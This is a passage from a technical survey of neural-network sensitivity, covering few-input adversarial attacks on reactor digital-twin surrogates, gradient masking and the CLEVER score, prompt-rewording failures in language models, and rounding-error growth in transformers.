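An attacker who controls only a few inputs cannot perturb the input vector in every direction. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, using networks that stand in for slow simulations of nuclear reactor equipment. Four networks predicted the pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. All four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on test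 data. The researchers then used a gradient-free search to change a few inputs, within their physical limits, to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

If sᵢ is the length of column i of the Jacobian, it measures how strongly input i alone affects the whole output. The researchers define the effective number of sensitive inputs as

d_eff = (s₁ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + … + s_d²)

This is 1 if a single input has all the influence and d if all d inputs have equal influence. Their measurements show that both this spread and the total sensitivity affect how vulnerable a network is to changes in a few inputs, although they first argue that only the spread does. A rough calculation combines the two by treating the total sensitivity as spread evenly over d_eff inputs. Changing k of those inputs can then exploit a fraction k/d_eff of the total, or all of it if k is at least d_eff. In the table, an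 attack succeeds if it causes an error of at least 30%.

| Network | d_eff | Total sensitivity (thousandths) | Within reach with 1, 3, 10 inputs | Attacks that succeeded with 1, 3, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 31 | 30, 31, 31 | 25%, 25%, 30% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 82 | 19, 56, 82 | 17%, 95%, 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 224 | 7, 21, 72 | 9%, 23%, 62% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 235 | 7, 22, 73 | 9%, 13%, 36% |

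Ranking the networks by the total alone would wrongly make MIMONet the most vulnerable, and ranking them by the spread alone would put POD-DeepONet first. The combined figure gives the observed order for each number of inputs, except that it does not separate NOMAD from MIMONet. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because there are only four networks and the calculation was done after the results were known. The combined figure also fails to give the observed order for one-input attacks with a threshold of 20%, where S-DeepONet was the least vulnerable.

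The Jacobian did better at showing where S-DeepONet would fail. Among the heat inputs, the length of an input's Jacobian column had a correlation of 0.99 with how often the search chose that input. Random changes to three of this network's inputs succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the changes the search found.

Some of the sensitivity may be correct. The study describes its errors as differences from the prediction for the unaltered inputs, but an exact simulation would also predict a different flow given a false inlet speed. Running the simulation on the altered inputs would be necessary to show how much of the change is a fault.

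### Gradient masking

On some of the reactor networks, gradient-free search worked better than following gradients. Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are of little use for finding them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it.

Hoffman and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a defence that divides the logits by a large number, here 100, before the softmax during training. The trained network appeared robust to gradient attacks that left out this division, because the limited precision of the gradients made those attacks fail. The network was fragile when the attack used the same division as the training.

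One remedy is to measure gradients at many points around the input instead of only at the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this with a score called CLEVER. For an image and a rival class, the program draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a fixed distance of the image. It computes the length of the logit gap's gradient at each point and keeps the largest length from each batch. It then fits these 500 maxima with a probability distribution that has a finite upper limit, and takes that limit as an estimate of the steepest slope nearby. The score is the image's logit gap divided by this slope, capped at the sampling distance. If the estimate were exact, the score would be a certified radius.

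The score was sometimes too high even without deliberate masking. When the target was the least likely class, 25% of images had a score on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, that exceeded the distance at which an attack succeeded. On two other ImageNet classifiers, at most 4% of images had such a score. For a small CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.60, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.26.

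*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the score can be wrong by any amount. Its example is an ordinary, vulnerable network that first rounds each input number up to the next multiple of 1/255. The rounding hardly affects the network's answers, since digital images usually have only 256 brightness levels. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so random sampling finds a gradient of zero at every point, and the score rates the network as extremely robust.

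The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a thousandth of each step, the staircase has slope 0 at 99.9% of points and slope 1,000 at the rest. Narrower ramps are steeper but less likely to be sampled, so an estimate based on samples can miss the steepest slope. Goodfellow therefore argued that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not a guaranteed bound.

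*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids saturated probabilities, and that random sampling is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. Both measures would probably help with defensive distillation, but they do not solve the problem in the staircase example, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere around the image.

### From a slope to a finite step

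For a network with a Lipschitz constant, the effect of a finite change δ is the sum of the effects of many tiny steps along the way:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ) δ dt

The Jacobian at x gives only the value at t = 0 and does not, by itself, limit the values further along. Even an exact local derivative therefore cannot show that a decision will stay the same after a step of a given size. Sampling more points does not solve this, because the function may be steep between them.

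A guarantee needs a limit on how fast the slope itself can change. Suppose the logit gap at x is 0.6 and its gradient has length 3, so the straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.2. If the gradient can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, then after a step of length r the gap is at least

0.6 − 3r − 5r²

This stays positive up to r = 0.158, so that is a certified radius. But the limit of 10 has to hold throughout the neighbourhood, and proving that it does raises the same problems as bounding a Lipschitz constant. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no such limit exists across those points.

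A large Jacobian is more directly useful than a small one because its top singular vector gives a specific input change to try on the network. If that change flips the decision, the failure is real regardless of the derivative. Tests on text always have to make an actual edit and check the decision, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token.

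## Prompts: whether measured sensitivity predicts wrong answers

Before asking whether a language model is ill-conditioned at a prompt, one has to decide which other prompts are close to it.

### What counts as a small change

One candidate is edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The table applies it to the instruction "Delete everything except the photos".

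| Altered instruction | Word edits | Same request? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete evrything except the photos | 1 | yes |
| Remove everything except the photos | 1 | yes |
| Delete everything including the photos | 1 | no |
| Keep the photos and delete everything else | 7 | yes |

By this count, the instruction that would destroy the photos is much closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase is. If we count characters instead, the one-word changes have sizes of 1, 4 and 8, but the paraphrase is still the furthest away.

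Another candidate is the distance between the vectors inside the model. A language model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and each layer replaces these vectors with new ones, called hidden states. Researchers usually compare two prompts by the hidden states at their last tokens, because the model predicts the next token from there. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) made up to three edits of one kind to a prompt: typing errors, changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, or synonym replacements. For most of their 11 models and five datasets, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest and synonyms least. Liu and Chu attribute this to misspelt words splitting into different tokens. By this measure "evrything" is probably a larger change than "Remove", although it changes fewer characters.

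A hidden-state distance also includes part of the model's response. If the first half of a network magnifies a difference tenfold, the distance halfway through is ten times larger than at the input. Dividing the change in the output by that distance then measures the sensitivity of only the second half.

Judging brittleness requires knowing whether the correct answer stays the same when the prompt changes, which usually depends on meaning. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, call a change meaning-preserving if the possible interpretations of the text keep nearly the same probabilities. Nobody can compute those probabilities, so in practice a person or another model has to judge whether the meaning has changed. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, had an AI screen 600 rewrites from a published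 robustness benchmark under a strict standard. It rejected 339 of them, including every example of three of the six kinds of rewrite. These labels are preliminary, but they show how much a flip rate can depend on the judge. Whether two prompts have the same meaning is also a yes-or-no question, so it can't serve as the distance in a condition number.

### Condition numbers for discrete inputs

The condition number is defined in the limit as the permitted change to the input shrinks to zero. The smallest change to a prompt is one edit, so once the permitted change is smaller than that, the prompt cannot change. Every model therefore has a condition number of 0 at every prompt.

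The derivative is defined again if we treat the embeddings as the input. But most points in embedding space correspond to no text, and replacing one token with another is not a small step. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings 0 and 1. At embedding t, the gap between the logits of two answers is cos(πt) in one model and cos(2πt) in another. At t = 0, both models have a gap of 1 and a slope of 0, so no first-order measure at that point can distinguish them. Replacing the first token with the second moves t from 0 to 1, which changes the gap to −1 in the first model and flips its answer, but leaves the gap at 1 in the second.

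The alternative is to use only real texts, choose a set of rewrites, and record the largest or average change in the output. Dividing each change by an edit distance gives something like a Lipschitz constant restricted to those rewrites. A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of rewrites that change the answer. Averages can hide rare failures, since the average change may be small even if one rewrite in a hundred flips the answer. This is a problem for Hiremath and Hiremath's theory, which bounds the worst-case risk using the largest change in the model's predictions, then substitutes the average. The average can be smaller, so the substitution invalidates the bound.

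For text prompts, the counterpart of backward error is the smallest number of edits that changes the answer, but finding it can take an enormous search. A 50-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about five million variants that differ in one token and 12 trillion that differ in two.

### A first-order bound across models

Liu and Chu apply the first-order theory to hidden states. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, g the gradient of log p with respect to the hidden state, and Δh the change that a rewording makes to that state. Then

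Δ log p ≈ g · Δh, which is at most ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ in size

They call the product an upper bound on the change in log p, but it bounds only the linear approximation of that change. The real change can exceed the product when Δh is large.

They tested models with at most 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates, which differ in phrases such as "Please answer the following question". They then compared the bound, averaged over the layers, with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. For each question, this score is the share of template pairs in which the model is right with one template and wrong with the other. For example, if a model is right with 9 of the 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree and the score is 0.41.

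Within each family, models with larger bounds had higher scores. This is weak evidence that the bounds are predictive, because each family has only two or three models and comparing whole models does not show which answers will flip. The study has no held-out test and does not compare the bounds with confidence or margin. Accuracy could also explain the correlation, since a model that is nearly always right must have a low score.

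Liu and Chu attribute prompt sensitivity to language models moving equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier moves pictures of the same class together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 to about 70 across the layers. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, but they can't have done this for the language model, because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. If the language model's hidden states also get longer with depth, the relative difference between equivalent prompts may not grow at all.

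They also replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's three-quarters of the way through Qwen1.5-4B, which reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 0.73. The displacement therefore contributes to that difference, as expected in any network whose later layers use the hidden state. The experiment doesn't test whether the displacement's length predicts wrong answers.

In nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next-token logit than the question did. But a logit shift shared by all the answer options would leave the answer unchanged.

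### Stability at the output layer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, measure how far the last hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by a set amount. Their Token Constraint Bound is that amount, which they set to 1, divided by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J of the probabilities. They prove that

‖J‖² = Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²

where oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is the vector that the model multiplies by the hidden state to get that token's logit, and μ is the average of these vectors weighted by probability.

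With two possible tokens whose vectors are a distance 1 apart, the norm is √2 p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the top token. The bound is 2.8 when p is 50% and 71 when p is 99%, so in this case it is just another measure of confidence. With many tokens, the bound can also be large when confidence is low. If N tokens are equally likely, the norm falls roughly like 1/√N, so the bound rises like √N. It rises even though the slightest movement of the hidden state would change which token is on top, because the bound concerns movement of the whole list of probabilities, not a change in the top token.

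The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in the main experiments, fit this analysis. Over 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of tokens in contention and at −0.40 with the margin, so predictions with larger margins tended to look less stable. Over 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the bound correlated at 0.62 with the margin.

A wrong answer can be highly stable. In one problem, Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and $60 in total for 12 trees, so he trims an average of 20 branches per tree. The model solved it with a bound of 8.2. When the researchers added the irrelevant fact that Felix works 7 days a week, the model got it wrong with a bound of 47. When they kept that fact but used a prompt without worked examples, the model also got it wrong, with a bound of about 49,000. On such problems, they typically measured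 the bound after the model had written out its reasoning, just before the final answer. By then, a mistake in the reasoning may already have determined the answer.

The best evidence that the bound adds information beyond the model's confidence comes from using it to help choose prompts. Under small changes, prompts chosen this way had a worst-case accuracy of 65%, compared with 40% for prompts chosen by the probability of the right answer. But Liu and colleagues revised the prompts in the 65% group for accuracy and stability together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound. They also report no held-out test of whether the bound predicts which answers will be wrong.

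### Reworded arithmetic and growth through the layers

Differences between two prompts can also grow or shrink as they pass through the network. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for such growth in three models from 2023 and 2024. They reworded 677 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection, either by changing people's names or by writing numbers differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the reworded one.

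| Model | Names changed | Numbers rewritten | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

Random sampling can't explain the flips, because the models always chose the most probable token. The largest rate is surprising because it implies that Mistral-7B solved at least 63.1% of the original problems and at most 36.9% of the same problems with rewritten numbers. Part of the drop could come from the scoring, for instance if the program that extracts answers treats "18 dollars" and "$18" differently. The rates leave out problems that a model got wrong at first and right after the rewording.

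Han and colleagues traced the flips by applying the output layer to the hidden state at every layer, which gives a provisional next-token prediction at each one. Their Cascading Amplification Index is the share of steps between layers at which the difference between the two prompts' predictions grows, counting from the first layer where the top predictions differ. The index ignores how much the difference grows, so it is not a gain in the sense of numerical analysis. Successive differences of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 give an index of 1, while 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 1/3.

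The usual score for such a predictor is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. The score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The index scored 0.679 for Mistral-7B, 0.593 for Llama-3-8B and 0.560 for Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues compared the index only with the position of the first differing layer, which predicted failures better for Qwen2.5-7B and worse for the other two models. They did not compare the index with confidence or margin, or test it on other kinds of rewording or larger models.

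### Margin, displacement and gain

Hu and colleagues ran the strongest test of the four. They used two larger and newer models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, and 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each question had six published rewrites. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly in their original form and tried to predict which rewrites it would get wrong.

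Their score combines the margin on the original question, the displacement and the gain. The displacement is the distance between the hidden states of the original and the rewrite at one layer, and the gain is the distance at a later layer divided by the displacement. For Qwen, which has 64 layers, these are layers 52 and 54. The researchers set the weights by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. For each test on MMLU, they left out one kind of rewrite and a fifth of the questions when fitting the regression, then scored the omitted kind on the omitted questions. For ReClor, a collection of logical reasoning questions, they kept the weights from MMLU.

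| Test | Rewrites that failed | AUROC, margin alone | AUROC, all three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B on MMLU | 193 of 2,394 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B on MMLU | 185 of 2,568 | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-32B on ReClor | 15 of 604 | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B on ReClor | 14 of 680 | not reported | 0.934 |

On MMLU, sensitivity clearly helps predict wrong answers beyond what the margin predicts alone. The figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layers using the same questions they evaluated on. For Qwen, the figure would have been 0.877 if the measurement had ended at layer 48 and 0.916 if it had ended at layer 56.

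Every rewrite of a question has the same original margin, so comparing rewrites of the same question controls for it. For Qwen, 92 questions had both failed and successful rewrites. Comparing displacements identified the failed rewrite 68% of the time, comparing gains 78%, and using both 81%.

On ReClor, the combined score's AUROC for Qwen was 0.03 lower than the margin's alone. There were only 15 failures, and each can shift the AUROC by up to 0.067, so a single failure could account for the whole gap. The result neither confirms nor refutes the gain seen on MMLU. The combined score also predicted an average failure rate of 10.0% when the true rate was 2.5%, so a risk threshold set on one dataset would not carry over to the other.

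The score did help find failures. Hu and colleagues used it to search for rewrites of 241 new MMLU questions, without looking at the model's answers to them. Of the rewrites selected as risky, 20.0% failed, compared with 2.5% of those selected as safe. They did not compare these rewrites with ones chosen by margin alone.

A more direct use of the first-order theory failed. For Qwen, the researchers multiplied the displacement at layer 32 by the gradient of the margin there to estimate how much of the margin each rewrite would remove. The theory predicts a flip when this estimated loss exceeds the margin. The loss almost never did, although 193 answers flipped, and the estimate had an AUROC of only 0.683. The same kind of calculation at layer 54 worked much better. On ReClor, adding it to the three numbers raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000, though with only 14 failures. But it requires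 running the rewritten prompt through most of the network, and finishing the run would give the answer itself.

### Large displacements that do no harm

Whether a displacement of the hidden state changes the answer depends on its direction as well as its length. For 72 rewritten questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, Hu and colleagues moved the hidden state at layer 54 halfway back to its value for the original question. This restored 51.4% of the correct answers and raised the margin by 2.15 on average. Moving the state the same distance in random directions restored 2.8% and raised the margin by 0.01.

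In another experiment, the researchers kept the displacement and gain of a failed rewrite but gave it part of the direction of a successful rewrite of the same question. This corrected 33 of 44 answers (75%), compared with about 39% for matched random directions. The reverse exchange made 34% of successful rewrites fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. Two rewrites with the same displacement and gain can therefore have different outcomes.

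Which rewrites cause wrong answers also depends on the order of the answer options. On a new set of ReClor questions, the researchers presented each rewrite with its options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that led to a wrong answer in at least one order, 28 did so in only one and none did so in all four. A rewrite may therefore cause an error only when the right answer is in a particular position, such as option C.

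### What a fair test would require

A fair test would fix the rewrites in advance and have people check, without seeing the model's answers, that each rewrite has the same correct answer as the original. It would also include edits that should change the answer, such as replacing "except" with "including", because otherwise a model could look robust by ignoring the wording.

A sensitivity measure should predict wrong answers better than measures that take less compute, tested on the same cases. The margin is one such measure. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest two others, entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and agreement among repeated answers. They report that combining sensitivity with entropy works better than entropy or agreement alone, but they don't name the models or datasets. They also compare results from a model they retrained with baselines from the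 original model.

The forecast also has to be made before the model answers the rewritten prompt. The measures that Hu and colleagues and Han and colleagues use require running that prompt, which already produces the answer. A real forecast would use only the original prompt, or measure sensitivity on five rewrites and predict the result of a sixth. In the second case, the natural baseline would be the number of times the answer flipped among the first five.

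Researchers should choose the layers and fit the weights on one collection, then test on new questions, kinds of rewrite and models. They also need enough failures, and at Qwen's 2.5% failure rate on ReClor, collecting 200 would take 8,000 rewrites. The forecast probabilities should match the observed rates, because someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, as well as how it ranks against other answers.

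A fitted score can predict wrong answers even if the theory behind it is wrong, because regression can give weight to any number related to failure. The theory itself predicts, without fitted weights, that an answer flips when the estimated loss of margin exceeds the margin. A test of the framework should report how often this prediction holds at each layer, as Hu and colleagues did at layer 32.

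All four studies need access to hidden states, so outside researchers can repeat them only on models with public weights. The largest model in any of them has 32 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues ran it with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. No one has yet tested whether their result holds for larger models that reason at length before answering.

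## Rounding errors and their growth through the layers

The previous sections covered changes made to the input. A computer also introduces small errors when it rounds, which it does to nearly every number it calculates. Von Neumann, Turing and Wilkinson developed their theory for this kind of error, so it applies directly to rounding in networks.

### One operation and a long sum

The standard model of floating-point arithmetic treats each operation as exact up to a small relative error:

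computed(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

Here "op" is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and u is the unit roundoff, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.000006%) in single precision and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.4%) in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

Just above 256, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 and rounding gives 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which is one reason the same prompt can get different answers in batches of different sizes, as the next section describes.

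Layers consist mostly of long sums. If a layer has n inputs, each of its outputs is a sum of n products, and each product passes through at most n roundings. It therefore ends up multiplied by up to n factors of the form 1 + δ. Together these factors are at most 1/(1 − u)ⁿ, which is no more than 1/(1 − nu) when nu is below 1. Subtracting 1 gives the largest relative error in a product:

nu / (1 − nu)

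This worst case requires every rounding error to push the result in the same direction. If each error has mean zero regardless of the earlier ones, the errors partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. The relative error is then at most about λ√n u with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−λ²/2), for any λ > 0. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, satisfies this assumption. Ordinary rounding is not random, so the assumption is an idealisation in that case.

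The table compares the two constants for a sum of 4,096 products, with λ = 1. TF32 is a format that some graphics processors use for multiplication.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Worst case | √n version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Single precision | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.02% | 0.0004% |
| TF32 | 0.05% | no bound | 3% |
| Bfloat16 | 0.4% | no bound | 25% |

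Hardware usually avoids the problem in the last two rows by multiplying numbers in a short format and adding the products in single precision. Rounding the two factors of each product to bfloat16 then causes an error of up to 0.8%, and the 4,096 additions contribute at most another 0.02%.

### How gains multiply

Suppose each layer multiplies the relative error it receives by a gain g and adds a new error ε of its own. After L layers the total is

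ε(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1))

The next table gives the result for 32 layers. The last column assumes that each layer adds one bfloat16 rounding error, 2⁻⁸.

| Gain per layer | Growth of an error in the input | Total of the layers' own errors | Total in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 9.7ε | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 32ε | 12.5% |
| 1.05 | 4.8 | 75ε | 29% |
| 1.2 | 340 | 1,700ε | over 100% |

Gains of 1.05 and 1.2 would be hard to tell apart in a single layer, but compounded over 32 layers they give total gains that differ by a factor of about 70. Multiplying the worst-case gains overestimates the growth for the same reason that multiplying layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant.

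### Rounding as a change in the weights

Beuzeville and colleagues use backward error to separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the network. A computed sum is Σ wᵢxᵢ(1 + θᵢ), where each θᵢ is a small accumulated rounding error. This equals the exact sum for slightly different weights, wᵢ(1 + θᵢ), so rounding has the same effect as a small change in the weights.

The activation function φ needs one more step. Suppose the computer returns φ(v)(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most ℓu and ℓ is a small constant (2 for tanh in their tests). For φ to give that output exactly, v would have to change by a relative amount δ/κ, where κ is the condition number of φ at v. Combining the two steps, the computed output of the layer is exact for weights that differ from the true ones by a relative amount of at most about

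(n + ℓ/κ)u

The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so the computed output of the whole network is the exact output of a network whose weights each differ from the originals by at most this much. The bound contains no product over the layers. Depth affects only the forward error, which is at most the backward error times the network's condition number with respect to both its weights and its input.

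The term ℓ/κ can be large where the activation function is flat. For tanh at v = 5, κ is about 0.0009, so the term is about 2,200. Beuzeville and colleagues therefore recommend higher precision for activation functions in such regions. But the backward error is large there because the output is insensitive to v, and the output is still accurate to within 2u. Higher precision helps only if a later layer depends on the small difference between that output and 1.

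They also prove versions of the bound in which √n replaces n. If the weights behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, a constant of about 2.5 replaces n. They note that the weights of several large trained networks have roughly this distribution, which may help explain why such networks tolerate low precision.

The bounds are hard to check because computing the exact backward error is the same kind of problem as finding an optimal adversarial attack. The researchers instead replaced the network with its linear approximation and found the smallest relative change in weights and input that would account for the computed output. They ran the networks in single precision and used double precision as the reference.

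On random one-layer networks with positive weights, the √n bound matched the rounding errors almost exactly. With mean-zero weights it overestimated them, and the version without n fitted better. The same was true of two trained networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, which labelled about 90% of FashionMNIST test images (small pictures of clothing) correctly.

These experiments used λ = 1, which makes the probability 1 − 2e^(−1/2) negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For the bound to hold with 99% probability across all 897,000 weights of the fully connected network, λ must be about 6. The experiments therefore show only that √n describes typical errors well. They also used only ten images at each stage of training and measured errors in the outputs, without counting changed labels.

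The convolutional network's backward error was about a tenth of the fully connected network's, but its forward error was similar, which implies a condition number about ten times as large. Beuzeville and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers typically make networks more sensitive, but this comparison is weak evidence for that because it covers only two networks, which also differ in depth and width.

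### Normalisation and softmax

Budzinskiy and colleagues bound the rounding error of each transformer component and then combine the bounds. Rounding can cause larger errors in some components than in others.

Transformers rescale each token's vector before every block. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries and then divides by the length of the result. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, only divides. Subtracting the average can magnify errors. For the vector (1000, 1001), the average is 1000.5, and subtracting it leaves −0.5 and 0.5. An error of one part in a million in the average is about 0.001, which is 0.2% of the entries that remain. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that RMSNorm's rounding error is small for every input.

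The difference matters because vectors inside language models often have one entry far larger than the rest. For certain vectors of this kind with 4,096 entries, the error bound for LayerNorm is at least 64u relative to the largest output. This is a difference in stability, and neither method is always better conditioned as a function.

Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, can be ill-conditioned even though its computation is stable. Blanchard, Higham and Higham showed that, for n scores, each computed weight has a relative error of at most about (n + 3)u. This bound assumes that the scores are exact, but rounding can change them. Suppose two scores are both 100. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so rounding can move each score by up to 0.25 and open a gap of 0.5 between them. The weights then change from 50% each to 62% and 38%.

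Programs normally subtract the largest score from all the others before exponentiating, because e¹⁰⁰ is too large for single precision. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that this step makes the computation at most four times as sensitive to errors in the scores.

The same analysis also suggests why softmax remains accurate for very long texts, even though the factor n + 3 is about a million for a million tokens. In trained models, most of the weight usually goes to a few tokens, and the other terms are so small that adding them to the running total leaves it unchanged. Each of these additions loses only the term itself, and the lost terms are negligible even when combined. In an example where 100 of a million tokens matter, the relative error is about 140u instead of a million times u. This result requires a high-scoring token to come early in the sum, which is common because many attention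 heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens.

### Growth of the residual stream

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every block adds its output to this vector. An existing error therefore passes through with a gain of 1, and the block adds a second error because its input contained the first. But the block first rescales its input, which divides the existing error by the length of the vector. If the vector has grown tenfold, the same absolute error has a tenth of the effect on the block.

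Budzinskiy and colleagues express this as a gain at block m of

1 + χ/m^υ

where χ depends on the size of the weights, and υ describes how fast the stream grows. If the stream does not grow, υ is 0. If the blocks' outputs point in unrelated directions, its length grows roughly like √m and υ is 0.5, which is typical early in training. If they all push in one direction, υ is 1. With χ = 0.2 and 32 blocks, the gains multiply to about 340 when υ = 0, to 6.8 when υ = 0.5 and to 2.2 when υ = 1. In general, the growth of the bound with depth is exponential in the first case and polynomial in the last.

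Designers often scale down the weights that write to the residual stream to keep deep networks stable. Smaller weights add smaller errors to the stream, but if the stream shrinks by the same factor, the next block enlarges those errors by that factor when it rescales its input, so the two effects cancel. The theory therefore predicts that scaling these weights changes the relative error only if it changes how the stream grows.

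The researchers tested this on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 100 texts of 1,024 tokens through it in single precision and compared the results with those from double precision. They also ran a version of the model with random weights.

The bound did not usefully predict the size of the error, because the weights were so large that χ was far above 1. The researchers call the resulting worst-case bound "practically vacuous". The theory was partly right about how the error grows. With random weights, the error grew more slowly than exponentially, as predicted, and more slowly than the bound allowed. With trained weights, the absolute error grew exponentially, though slowly, whereas the theory suggested polynomial growth. The researchers think this is because trained weights vary in size from block to block, while the theory assumes identical blocks.

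The prediction about scaling was more accurate. With random weights, multiplying the weights that write to the stream by a constant multiplied the absolute error by the same constant and barely changed the relative error. The same was true with trained weights, except when the multiplier rose from 2 to 5. This changed the pattern of growth in the stream, and the error stopped being proportional to the multiplier until the new pattern had settled. The analysis is more useful for identifying what controls the error than for calculating its size.

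### Using precision where it matters

One practical use of such analysis is to decide which numbers need accurate arithmetic. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, start from the condition number of a single sum,

Σ|wᵢxᵢ| / |Σwᵢxᵢ|

This number is 1 if all the terms have the same sign. For the two terms 1 and −0.999, it is 1999, as for the subtraction in the first section. They show that the relative error in each output of a layer is proportional to this number times the condition number of the activation function there. A badly conditioned sum can therefore be harmless. For example, ReLU turns a clearly negative sum into zero whether or not its last digits are correct.

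The algorithm computes every sum in low precision, estimates the two condition numbers from the results, and recomputes only the sums for which the product of these numbers exceeds a threshold. On small fully connected networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, it often gave a better trade-off between accuracy and use of computing resources than using one precision throughout.

*LAMP* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to attention scores in GPT-2. An error in a token's score changes its softmax weight p by about p(1 − p) times the error. An error of 0.1 therefore changes a weight of 60% by about 2.4 percentage points, but a weight of 0.1% by only about 0.01 percentage points. The method computes all scores in low precision, then recomputes in higher precision those whose errors would change the weights most.

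One paper reports tests on GPT-2 XL that summed the products for each score in bfloat16 and then recomputed 0.9% of the scores in single precision. The predictions were as close to those of full single precision as if every sum had used TF32, which keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16. In some settings, recomputing about 1% of the scores reduced the error by a factor of up to 100. The paper gives an average of 8.9 binary digits per score for the bfloat16 test, but recomputing 0.9% of the scores would give about 7.2, so one of the paper's two figures is probably wrong.

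In two comparisons, recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect, and neither did recomputing the scores whose own sums were worst conditioned. The sensitivity of the next operation did identify the important scores. A condition number can therefore predict where accuracy matters if it refers to the right function, which here is the next operation.

The researchers simulated the low-precision additions because current hardware does not support them in the form the method needs, and they report no running times. The method must also hold all the attention weights in memory, which is impractical for long texts. *LampAttention* (2026) adapts the method to FlashAttention, a widely used algorithm that processes the scores in pieces and tracks the largest so far. *LampAttention*'s bound on the error in the attention weights is largest when that running maximum is a low-precision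 score.

### Changes smaller than the rounding steps

Rounding also limits what one can learn by making tiny changes to an input. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this in the language models Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved the input embedding a distance ε in a direction v, measured how far the final hidden state moved, and divided that distance by ε. In exact arithmetic, this ratio would approach the length of Jv as ε shrinks, where J is the Jacobian.

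They describe three regimes. Changes below a threshold do not affect the output at all. Just above the threshold, in what they call the chaotic regime, the output jumps and the ratio can exceed a million. For much larger changes, such as ε = 0.1, the ratio is larger in directions with larger singular values, as the theory of conditioning predicts.

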